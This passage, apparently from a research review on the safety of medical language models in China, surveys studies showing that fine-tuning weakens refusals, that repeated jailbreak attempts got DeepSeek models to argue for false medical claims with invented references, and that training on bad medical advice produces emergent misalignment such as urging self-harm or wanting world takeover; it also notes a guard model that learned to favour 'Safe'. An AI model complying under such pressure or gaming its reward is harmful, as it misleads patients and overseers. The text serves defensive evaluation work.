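About a third of the papers that named a model did not identify the exact version or settings. Published medical research is overwhelmingly about general models. Models built for medicine, such as HuatuoGPT, never made up more than 2.6% of mentions in any quarter, though the true share in China is probably higher because PubMed covers few journals in Chinese.

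The delay is less of a problem for a hospital that runs open weights. A company can change or withdraw a model it offers online, and old test results then describe a model nobody can use. A downloaded file stays the same until the hospital replaces it or trains it further, so a careful test of that file from 2025 still applies. The test can't show whether a newer model would now serve the hospital's patients better.

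## Measuring what medical fine-tuning does to safety

Exams and simulated consultations test a model's medical knowledge, but they don't test whether it would refuse to help someone poison a relative. Many base models were trained to refuse such requests, and medical fine-tuning can undo some of that training. To find out whether its model has become less safe, a team has to give it the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers.

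### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did this with two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 requests that the two companies' rules prohibit, such as requests for malware or fraud, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the shares of answers that scored 5:

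| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca with Meta's recommended settings raised the number of answers with the worst score from one to 53. The damage was generally greater with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which make training more abrupt. Training on examples of harmful behaviour did far more damage than training on everyday examples, but a medical team would not normally use harmful ones.

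Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may forget its refusal training as it learns other things, or it may learn to comply in general, because every example in an ordinary dataset shows an assistant doing what the user asked. The training prevents neither, because the loss depends only on how closely the model imitates the training answers. If none of those answers is a refusal, two models that imitate the medical answers equally well get the same loss, even if one has lost half of its refusals and the other has kept them all.

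*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model from Meta, write its own answers, and then trained the model on those. This made it only slightly more harmful, much less so than training on the original answers did. The self-written answers also did what the user asked, so learning to comply can't explain most of the effect. Unfamiliar text seems to matter more. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes its weights very little.

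If that is right, it is a problem for medical teams, because they fine-tune a model to teach it material it doesn't know. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on a method for preserving refusals, reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only about 62% to 67% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA training on MedQA, the English medical exam questions, even though such questions don't encourage harm.

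### The same training, different scores

A single before-and-after comparison can still mislead. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and a 7-billion-weight model from Mistral on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. They tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. A model fails a request if its answer gives substantial help.

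After four passes through Dolly with the same settings, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B could fail on 73% of the requests and another on 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Answers also varied when the researchers repeated a request to the same model. In one run, a copy refused to write abuse about Asian students and reproached the user, but in another it wrote the abuse.

The general finding held up, as fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination of model and dataset. But if a team trains one medical model, tests it once and finds it 5 points worse than its base, the difference could be due to the seed. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating runs and testing models at all the settings that users can change.

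They also found that a model can comply with a harmful request without producing harmful content. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, one model wrote a bland sentence about the economy, which SORRY-Bench counted as a failure. The Mistral model's answer to the same request was abusive.

When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, the model became less harmful. They took this as a sign that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. Anyone who fine-tunes downloaded weights has to provide their own. All these tests were in English and used general data, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a Chinese medical model.

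### What counts as a failure

General tests such as SORRY-Bench contain few medical requests, but MedSafetyBench (Han et al., 2024) consists entirely of them. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) describes it as a test of compliance with the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A model fails if it helps with something those principles forbid, which would include the forged sick note.

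PatientSafetyBench, part of the MedRiskEval project, covers five kinds of risk to patients. Patients' questions need their own test because even an innocent question can get a dangerous answer.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) introduced MedHarm, a set of 1,100 high-risk medical queries, with 110 in each of ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose, dangerous drug interactions and harm to pregnant women. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds removed the implausible ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% sound like professional questions, as if the user were writing a toxicology report, so a model that answers anyone who sounds like a doctor will do badly on them.

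MedHarm uses four measures:

- *Unsafe response rate* is the share of answers with any unsafe medical content, even if the answer is partial or hedged.
- *Actionable harm rate* counts only answers with concrete guidance that someone could follow, such as a dose.
- *Refusal adequacy* is a score for how well a refusal prevents the harm. A bare "I cannot help" gets half marks.
- *Safe helpfulness* rewards an answer that leaves out the dangerous details but still gives useful medical guidance.

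If someone asks which household medicine would kill an elderly man without arousing suspicion, an answer that names a drug is unsafe even if it urges caution. Adding the dose also makes it actionable. The best answer refuses, explains why, and tells the user where to get urgent help if someone is in danger.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the answers. In a check on 200 queries, it agreed with human annotators on 91% of verdicts about unsafe content and 88% of those about actionable harm. This agreement is high enough to detect large differences between models, but not differences of one or two percentage points.

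The safety score for HuaTuo differs from all of these measures because it rated whether an answer could mislead a user into danger. The measures also differ from one another in how they treat a model that refuses too much. A model that refused everything would have an unsafe response rate of zero, but it would be useless to a nurse who needs to know the maximum dose of morphine. A good test therefore also needs harmless requests.

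### Fourteen medical models and a hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto built such a test for an unusual setting, a robot that helps in a hospital room. Each language model received a description of the room, which contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical devices, and a list of 11 things the robot could do. It then received one harmful instruction, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another patient's medicine. The test included 270 such instructions in nine categories. The model could refuse or reply with a plan of action. GPT-5.4 judged the response, and the model failed if it violated at least one principle of medical ethics.

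The researchers also had each harmful instruction rewritten into a harmless one of similar length, to catch models that refuse everything. Few of the 72 models did so. The average refusal rate for harmless instructions was 11.9%, and models that refused more harmful instructions did not generally refuse more harmless ones.

Fourteen of the 72 models were medical, and the researchers compared them with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the 14 had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but if medical tuning made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time (p = 0.451).

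The results behind this average differed greatly between developers. The UltraMedical models violated the principles less often than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models violated them more often. Google's MedGemma was worse than its counterpart in the 4-billion-weight version and better in the 27-billion one. The effect of medical tuning on safety therefore depends on how developers do it. With only 14 pairs, several from the same developers, the study could easily miss a moderate overall effect, so the average does not show that medical tuning leaves safety unchanged.

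The choice of base model made much more difference. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Among the open models, larger and newer ones did better. A hospital that has to keep patient data on its own computers may have to choose from the open-weight models, which are the less safe group.

These figures are only limited evidence about medical chatbots because they come from a robot setting. No physical robot was used, and the models had to answer in a rigid computer format. Nakao and Takemoto note that models which refuse reliably in conversation often refuse less in such formats. Some instructions were also ambiguous. One told the robot to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which is a violation if a visitor says it but may be routine if a doctor does. GPT models wrote nearly all the instructions, checked them and judged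 the answers, so the same blind spots could affect all three steps. Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 judgements themselves and found them reasonable. None of the medical models was built for Chinese patients.

### Opposite results for UltraMedical

MedHarm gives a very different picture of UltraMedical. These five models all derive from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Actionable answers |
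|---|---|---|
| Plain base model | 59.7% | – |
| Instruct (Meta's chat version) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Aloe-Beta | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

UltraMedical, which was fine-tuned from the chat version, gave unsafe answers to about 670 of the 1,100 queries, compared with about 18 for the chat version. Random seed variation is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In the robot study, however, the UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts.

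The most likely reason is that the models started from different levels of safety in the two tests. Every Llama model in the robot study violated the principles in more than 60% of cases, so medical tuning had little safety left to remove. On MedHarm, the chat version refused almost everything, so tuning could reduce its safety much more. UltraMedical may also have carried out fewer harmful robot commands because it was worse at writing commands, though the study doesn't test this. MedHarm is the more relevant test for a team building a medical chatbot because it uses written questions and answers.

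The table also shows that whether a medical model looks safer depends on which model it is compared with. Aloe-Beta's medical training, which included safety examples, cut unsafe answers from 59.7% in the plain base model to 23.9%, so Li, Sun and colleagues count it as a model that became safer. But a hospital choosing between finished models would find Meta's general chat version, built from the same base, far safer than Aloe-Beta.

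Medical tuning doesn't have to do this much damage. Instruct-Medical-Finetuned gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of the queries, about 35 more queries than the chat version. The increase could be a small but real loss of safety, or it could be partly luck. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the training objective as well as on whether the training data includes medical material.

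### Training on bad advice

The studies so far used data that developers believed to be good. Other researchers have deliberately trained models on bad advice and found that the models also gave harmful answers on subjects well outside the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

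Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), which reused their data, the typical results are models that recommend self-harm or express a desire to take over the world in reply to unrelated questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models with different pretraining all became misaligned after tuning on the medical set. The same happened with risky financial advice and with reckless advice about extreme sports. One of the four had seen extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI, which improved its initial behaviour but did not protect it once it was tuned.

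Researchers at OpenAI ran the most useful comparison for medical teams in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, then generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each field. All the wrong-answer sets caused misalignment to a similar degree, and more than insecure code did. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than the obviously wrong ones. The correct answers serve as a control, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites this work as evidence that harmless versions of the same datasets don't cause comparable misalignment, so the wrong content is responsible rather than the extra training alone.

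One explanation is that the model learns a character as well as a set of facts. If every answer in the training data gives harmful advice in a confident tone, "answer as someone who harms people" may be a simpler pattern to learn than a long list of separate medical errors, and that pattern applies to any subject.

This explanation also suggests that the result applies less to ordinary noisy data. HuaTuo's training set was of similar size, with about 8,000 pairs, and probably contained errors. But those errors were not skewed in one direction and were mixed with many correct answers. A false statement about metformin teaches the model a false fact without encouraging it to act maliciously.

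*Activation Oracles* reports an experiment that supports this. It trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on each of the three subjects, using an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only the Qwen model trained on bad financial advice became substantially misaligned, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). Bad medical advice produced negligible misalignment in both models, even though it made up half the training data. Real medical datasets should contain a much smaller share of errors, but the comparison isn't exact, because the other half of the data in this experiment was general conversation and not correct medical advice.

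Some real data may be closer to the deliberately bad data. If a team collected answers from a website that exaggerates the benefits of its own remedies, the errors would all be in the same direction. Subtle errors would also be hardest for a reviewer to spot.

A common precaution is to save copies of the model during training and keep one from before misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases this avoided emergent misalignment completely and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Bad medical advice was an exception because the misalignment appeared early and developed together with the trained ability, as might be expected when the task itself is to give reckless advice. In the same study, only 5 of the 15 affected models showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a team that tests for only one could miss the other.

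### Tests in other languages

Most of these results are for English. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested 13 models in 15 languages, including Chinese, with 28,800 questions on truthfulness, fairness, safety, robustness and privacy. The questions came mainly from MedlinePlus, an American health website with professional translations. Three of the models were medical: OpenBioLLM-8B, UltraMedical and MMed-Llama.

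The researchers tested safety with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Across the eight languages with the most training text, including Chinese, the three medical models resisted about 39% to 40% of the attempts, while GPT-4o-mini resisted 68%. DeepSeek-R1, a general model, resisted 38%, so medical training is not the only possible reason for a poor result.

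The researchers also asked the models about drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training data ended, and told them to decline if they didn't know the drug. In the same group of languages, the proprietary models declined about 90% to 95% of the time and the medical models only 29% to 39%. A patient who asked one of the medical models about a new drug would often have got an invented answer. A test of harmful requests can't detect this failure of clinical safety.

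CLINIC is limited as evidence about Chinese medical models because its main results average Chinese with English and six other languages, which could hide a problem specific to Chinese. It also doesn't compare the medical models with the base models they were tuned from, so it can't show whether tuning made them worse. Unexpectedly, the medical models resisted slightly more jailbreaks in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali than in the languages they handled best, possibly because they were less able to interpret the requests.

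*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test, comes closer. It uses three-turn conversations in which the user keeps pressing for something unethical, and a higher score means a safer model. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, from the Shenzhen group, scored below 4.0 by the third turn, lower than general models of similar size. The paper also compares models from another medical family, II-Medical, with the Qwen3 models they came from. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight model. The larger model's score fell more, so size alone did not prevent the decline.

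This is the best sign that medical tuning can weaken a Chinese base model's safety, although the test was in Japanese. The Zhongjing team tested its model with hostile queries in Chinese and found it safer than HuaTuo but less safe than ChatGPT, but these were finished models with different bases. None of these studies tests a Chinese medical model and its own base on harmful requests in Chinese. The experiment would be easy to run, since both sets of weights can often be downloaded. It would need queries written for China, with local drug names and the excuses a Chinese user might give.

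### The DeepSeek study behind the headline

*DeepSeek Matches GPT Accuracy But Fails Safety Tests* (Yesil, November 2026) reported that open models "break down almost completely" when someone pushes them to produce medical misinformation. The report is based on a study led by Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, published the day before. It matters for China because more than 820 hospitals there had installed DeepSeek's models by May 2025.

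For that study, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, collected 50 patient records from ten Chinese hospitals. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o, which the team used through Microsoft's Copilot, each diagnosed 30 of 47 cases fully correctly. In a separate test, the researchers asked seven models to write convincing statements in support of false medical claims, with references. If a model refused, they tried up to three more times with standard techniques for getting round refusals. These are the results for three of the models:

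| Model | Complied at once | Complied in the end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| GPT-4o (reasoning, Copilot) | 19 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Yesil gives only the final figures. The first column shows that the DeepSeek models refused a plain request more often than GPT-4o did. Under pressure, they dropped almost all of those refusals, while GPT-4o kept refusing in 15 cases. An ordinary user who makes one careless request might therefore be slightly better off with DeepSeek, but a determined user would nearly always get what they wanted from it.

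The 50 attempts also contain at most 14 different claims, because the team chose one for each of 14 medical specialties and repeated it for every record from that specialty. Some claims were plainly false, such as that smoking is healthy, but others were debatable, such as that coffee is bad for the heart. A model that argues for the coffee claim has not obviously done anything wrong.

The team translated the Chinese records into English and wrote all its prompts in English, so the study did not test safety in Chinese. It also used DeepSeek's public service rather than a hospital's own installation, which may have extra filters or different instructions. Yesil mentions neither the language nor the dates of the tests, which ran from 27 February to 12 March 2025, some 20 months before publication. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave unsafe answers to 7.8% of the MedHarm queries. MedHarm doesn't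 apply repeated pressure in the same way, so the figure doesn't show that DeepSeek has solved the problem.

Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor DeepSeek-R1 is a medical fine-tune, so the study can't show what medical training does to a model. It does show what a hospital would start from if it fine-tuned one of them. The result about references may matter most for everyday use. The seven models supplied 600 references, of which 336 were to publications that don't exist and another 51 were to real publications that didn't support the claim. A doctor who asks for evidence in good faith could run into the same problem, and would have to look up each reference to notice it.

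## Keeping a model safe through fine-tuning and after it

A model can be fine-tuned without becoming less safe. A team can remove or rewrite dangerous answers in the training data, add safety examples that clinicians have reviewed, and have a second model check the finished model's answers before patients see them. Researchers published a detailed example of each defence in 2026.

### Real doctors' answers as training data

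Researchers still train models on the 100,000 English conversations used for ChatDoctor, which came from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation service. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate how harmful every doctor's answer was on a scale of 1 to 5. Only 27.68% scored 1 or 2, the scores the team counts as relatively safe.

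The figure mainly measures how suitable the doctors' answers are for a chatbot to copy, so it doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of the doctors gave bad advice. The rating scale comes from PatientSafetyBench, the test of risks to patients, and was written for AI systems. One of its five risk categories is practising medicine without a licence, which includes prescribing a specific drug or working out a personal dose. A doctor may be right to do that, but a chatbot that imitates the doctor oversteps its role.

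Some of the replies were clearly dangerous. A parent wrote about a ten-year-old boy on antibiotics for a double ear infection. He was cold and sweaty, couldn't eat because of mouth sores, and had a temperature of 93.8°F (34.3°C). The doctor replied that a low temperature generally does no harm and that the boy would soon be normal, but a temperature that low in a sick child needs urgent assessment. Another reply gave a vaccination schedule to a student who had described a stiff jaw, shortness of breath and a fixed grin, which are signs of tetanus.

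Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 answers. Its version for the student called for emergency care at once and warned against driving there alone. They then divided the collection into three parts:

| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 25,000 | Rewritten answers that clinicians had checked |
| Candidates | 25,000 | 20,000 rewritten but unchecked answers, and 5,000 originals rated 4 or 5 |
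| Unscreened | 50,000 | Original answers |

Five clinicians checked the reviewed part in three rounds, so each read about 15,000 answers, which would take 500 hours at two minutes per answer. The team therefore looked for a way to use the reviewed answers to sort the candidates automatically.

### Learning a weight for each example

Their method, scalable bilevel data selection (S-BDS), gives every candidate a selection weight that determines how much it counts in training. It looks for the selection weights that would produce a model good at imitating the reviewed answers. This is a problem on two levels:

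$$\min_{\omega} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(\theta^*(\omega); s_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i \, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

On the lower level, shown on the right, the model's parameters θ are fitted to the N candidates z_i, each multiplied by its selection weight σ_i. On the upper level, the selection weights are adjusted to reduce the loss ℓ on the M reviewed answers s_i. Each selection weight comes from an adjustable number ω_i, the selector parameter:

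$$\sigma_i = N \, \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_j}}$$

If three candidates have selector parameters ln 4, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. Dividing each exponential by 6 and multiplying by 3 gives selection weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The first candidate now counts four times as much as each of the others, and the average weight is still 1.

S-BDS adjusts the model and the selection weights together, because solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the model after every small change to the weights. At each step, the model trains on one reviewed answer and one candidate, with at least 94% of the emphasis on the reviewed answer. The selector then shifts weight away from candidates that the model predicts poorly. Because the model learns mostly from reviewed answers, it should have trouble predicting a candidate that contradicts them, such as the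 reassurance about the cold child. It might also have trouble predicting an accurate answer about a rare disease, so the method could discard useful material.

Without a further restriction, the selector would tend to put all the weight on the easiest examples. S-BDS prevents this with an entropy term, which is lowest when the weights are even:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sigma_i}{N} \ln \frac{\sigma_i}{N}$$

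Suppose the model's losses on the three candidates are 1, 2 and 2, and the loss and the entropy term count equally:

| Selection weights | Average weighted loss | Entropy term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.67 | −1.10 | 0.57 |
| 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.33 | −0.87 | 0.47 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The bottom row would be best on loss alone, but the middle row is best once the entropy term is included, because it favours the first example without ignoring the other two.

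The entropy term matters because the team uses the weights to rank the candidates and keep the top 80%. If most weights are close to zero, their order means little. SEAL, the earlier method that S-BDS builds on, has no entropy term. On a general dataset, SEAL gave 42% of the total weight to the top 5% of examples, while S-BDS gave them 13%.

### Did selection make the models safer?

Shi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on the candidates that each method kept. GPT-4 judged how many of their answers to the 466 questions in PatientSafetyBench were safe. It also scored the models on HealthBench, the test of health conversations:

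| Training data | Llama, safe answers | Llama, HealthBench | Qwen3, safe answers | Qwen3, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates (standard tuning) | 57.30% | 15.10 | 79.83% | 30.78 |
| 20,000 chosen at random | 62.88% | 14.58 | 81.76% | 31.23 |
| 20,000 chosen by SEAL | 64.67% | 18.85 | 82.62% | 31.32 |
| 20,000 chosen by S-BDS | 69.31% | 19.04 | 85.62% | 31.78 |

S-BDS ranked first for safety on both models, but the result for random selection is a reason for caution. Dropping a fifth of the candidates at random barely changes the mix of safe and dangerous answers in the training data, yet Llama's share of safe answers rose by 5.6 points. Either the shorter training did less damage, or differences of this size can arise by chance. Shi and colleagues used a single random seed, and Fraser and colleagues had found that changing the seed alone could move a failure rate by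 nine points.

Random selection is the fairer baseline because it uses the same amount of data as S-BDS. S-BDS beat it by 6.4 points on Llama and 3.9 on Qwen3. Its lead over SEAL on Llama is about 22 of the 466 answers, and repeated runs would show whether that lead is real.

The experiment was also easier than a builder's task. Exactly 80% of the candidates were rewritten answers, and every method kept 80%, so a perfect selector could have removed all the dangerous originals. A builder would not know the right share in advance. The rewritten candidates also came from the same model and prompt as the reviewed answers, so a selector might have selected for GPT-5.6 Sol's style instead of safe content. DSIR, a method that compares the words used in the two sets, did no better than random selection, which is some evidence against this possibility.

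### How much safety data to add

In a second experiment, the team combined the 25,000 reviewed answers with the 20,000 that S-BDS had selected, and mixed this safety set with the 50,000 unscreened originals. The safety weight ρ is the chance that each training example comes from the safety set. Every model trained for the same number of steps:

| ρ | Llama, safe answers | Llama, HealthBench | Qwen3, safe answers | Qwen3, HealthBench |
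|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.98% | 19.94 | 69.74% | 33.46 |
| 0.25 | 42.71% | 20.51 | 71.89% | 33.89 |
| 0.5 | 55.58% | 21.28 | 78.54% | 34.20 |
| 0.75 | 64.16% | 20.10 | 82.62% | 33.19 |
| 1 | 74.68% | 19.80 | 86.27% | 33.02 |

The top row shows the results of training directly on real doctors' answers, as the ChatDoctor team did. Llama did worse in this row than with standard tuning in the first experiment because most of the candidates in that experiment had already been rewritten.

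Shi and colleagues present ρ as a way to balance safety against medical ability. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 made both models safer with little loss of medical ability. Llama's share of safe answers rose by 19 points and its HealthBench score fell by 1.5, while Qwen3 gained 8 points in safety and lost 1.2 on HealthBench. For a model that answers patients directly, the highest weight looks like the best choice, though a quarter of Llama's answers were still unsafe at that setting.

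The base model mattered about as much as the data. Qwen3 trained only on unscreened answers was safer than Llama trained with a safety weight of 0.75.

Shi and colleagues do not report how safe either model was before fine-tuning, despite the word "preserving" in their title. The results show that some training data left the models safer than other data did, but not whether any model kept its original safety. They could have tested the two original models without any further training.

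The gains might also be smaller on another test, because the team had the answers rewritten to avoid the same five risks that PatientSafetyBench measures. GPT-4's verdicts were reasonably reliable, matching clinicians' verdicts on 88.8% of 480 answers. All the data were in English and came from one website, and the test included no multi-turn conversations.

A Chinese team could copy the procedure cheaply, because selection and tuning together took seven to eight hours on one gaming graphics card. The main expense would be a new set of reviewed answers, since the English ones do not cover Chinese drug names, guidelines or hospital departments.

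### SafeMed-R1: safety training reviewed by clinicians

At the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partner institutions, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMed-R1*, trained a Chinese medical model on safety and ethics as well as medicine. They started from Qwen3-32B and prepared three kinds of data:

- *Medical reasoning* consists of more than 300,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, each with a written explanation. A language model generated or expanded them from public medical material.
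- *Safety and ethics scenarios* cover nine safety topics and eleven ethical ones, including drug safety, privacy and end-of-life care. They draw on guidance from the World Health Organization and on Chinese law.
- *Hostile requests*, about 10,000 of them in Chinese, ask for prescriptions that the model has no authority to write, for example, or tell it to play a doctor who ignores the rules.

Over two months, 160 physicians reviewed the medical reasoning and kept 311,088 of 362,130 items. At least two clinicians approved each item kept, so each physician did about 3,900 reviews on average, or 65 a day with no days off. Nine in ten physicians were residents, and almost half were in their first two years of residency. Reviewers working at that pace would probably catch obvious errors but could miss subtle ones.

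As an added automatic check, the team had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question up to five times and sent the 6.4% of questions where its answer never matched the key to an expert panel. This is a good way to find wrong answer keys, but it can't find a mistake that DeepSeek-R1 also makes.

Each training item is stored with its scores and edit history. If SafeMed-R1 gave a wrong answer about metformin, an auditor could find the training items on metformin and see what the reviewers had changed. Nobody can do this for HuaTuo. However, the auditor could not tell from the records which item caused a particular answer. Ding and colleagues may also have misread the records themselves. They call the structure of the reasoning a weak point because 94% of items scored 1 on what they describe as a scale from 0 to 2, but their marking guide lists only 0 and 1 for that property, so 1 is the top mark.

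Training had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning of all the model's weights on the medical, safety and ethics data, and the second was reinforcement learning on the hostile requests. In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each request, and a reward model scored them against principles of medical ethics. Training favoured the answers that scored above the average for that request.

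### Safer, but possibly too cautious

Unlike Shi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues tested the base model as well:

| Test | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench, harmfulness (1–5, lower is safer) | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| MedSafety (0–100) | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| MedEthics (0–100) | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Chinese medical exams, average | 77.7% | 78.3% | 79.6% |

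Medical fine-tuning made this model safer without lowering its exam scores. This is the clearest sign so far that a Chinese medical model can be trained without becoming less safe. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model without this safety training, scored 1.58 for harmfulness in the same test. But Ding and colleagues did not train a version of their model without the safety data, so it is unknown how much loss of safety those data prevented.

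Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added little. Every score on MedSafety and MedEthics is a multiple of two thirds of a point, which suggests that each test has about 150 questions. The extra gain on MedEthics may therefore amount to a single question. The tests also cover the same nine safety topics and eleven ethical topics as the training data, so the large gains partly reflect training on those topics.

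MedSafetyBench is more independent, but its average, like HuaTuo's safety score, doesn't show how many answers were dangerous. An average of 1.10 could mean that 10% of answers scored 2 (a slightly weak refusal) or that 2.5% scored 5 (full help with a harmful act), with the rest scoring 1. Ding and colleagues say that unsafe output fell by about 3 to 5%, but do not give the counts.

They also don't report how often the model refuses harmless requests. Their published scoring instructions would not penalise these refusals, because they treat every request as harmful and give the best mark to a refusal or a safe redirection. Exam scores wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a model that refuses to answer patients may still answer multiple-choice questions.

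A comparison with junior doctors gives indirect evidence that the model did not become useless. SafeMed-R1 and five doctors in their first two years after graduation answered 30 written cases, each with a hidden drug problem. In one, a 68-year-old woman on the heart drug digoxin was vomiting and had started to see yellow. A higher dose of her diuretic had probably lowered her potassium, and low potassium makes digoxin more toxic. She was also taking amiodarone, which raises digoxin levels.

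Three experts rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Their ratings for medical correctness did not differ significantly between SafeMed-R1 and the doctors, but for drug safety the model got a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 4 for the doctors. So the model does produce answers about toxic drugs when it is given a clinical case. The experts did not rate answers from the original Qwen3-32B, which might have scored just as high.

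To settle the question, the team would need harmless requests that closely resemble the hostile ones, as in the test Nakao and Takemoto built for their hospital robot.

### LingSante MedGuard: a second model checks the answer

A model will still give some unsafe answers even after careful training. A guard model checks each answer before the patient sees it and flags the unsafe ones. General guards such as Meta's Llama Guard screen for things like violence and crime, and can easily miss a wrong dose in a polite, fluent answer.

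*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built for medicine, part of the same LingSante family as Ant Group's medical model. Another team published a separate guardrail for telemedicine the same year. It extracts the medical claims from an answer and checks them against a source of medical knowledge.

LingSante MedGuard covers three domains of risk. *Medical safety* covers harm to the patient or delay in care, and corresponds closely to clinical safety. *Medical compliance* covers laws, professional rules and role limits, such as a ban on prescribing. *Medical ethics* covers consent, confidentiality and fair treatment. Because the guard receives the criteria to apply along with the answer and its context, the same answer can pass on ethics and fail on safety.

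The guard labels each answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gives a reason. Unresolved doubt counts as unsafe. If an answer recommends ibuprofen and the available information doesn't show whether the patient takes a blood thinner, the guard should flag it, even though the advice may be fine. This rule is sensible in a hospital with full records, but in a phone app, where patients seldom list all their medicines, it could cause a great many flags.

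The guard learned from seven specially trained models, called teachers. One teacher supplied judgements and reasons across all three domains. Six expert teachers each specialised in one kind of check:

| Expert | Kind of error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Medical rules | Advice to call a clinical study "quality improvement" to avoid an ethics review |
| Calculations | A wrong score for the severity of liver disease |
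| Invented findings | A report of free air in a CT image that doesn't show it |
| Outside evidence | A guideline on statins cited for a patient whose cholesterol is outside its range |
| Location of the risk | One sentence that discourages patients from seeking care if they can't pay |
| Reading reports | A measurement of 114 × 55 mm read as 11455 mm |

Training had two stages. In the first, the student model imitated finished outputs from the teachers. That alone leaves a gap, because in use the guard has to continue from its own words, which may already contain a mistake. In the second stage, the student therefore wrote its own outputs, and the appropriate teacher assessed every token. The training signal for token u is

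$$A = \ln q(u) - \ln \pi(u)$$

where q is the probability that the teacher gives the token at that point and π is the student's. Suppose the student wrote "Unsafe" with a probability of 0.4. If the teacher's probability was 0.8, A is ln 2, or 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher's was 0.1, A is −1.39, and training makes it less likely.

Only the student runs in the finished service, which keeps the cost down. The team also tried ordinary reinforcement learning for the second stage, but the model learned to favour "Safe", and the 4-billion-weight version's average score fell from 81.7% to 68.8%.

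### Strong on rules, weak on drugs

To test the guard, Li, Tian and colleagues built a benchmark of 14,588 answers in 11 subsets. The answers come in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that respond to the same case, so a guard can't succeed just by recognising risky topics. Physicians checked 500 answers from each domain and found that 96.0% to 99.2% of the labels were right.

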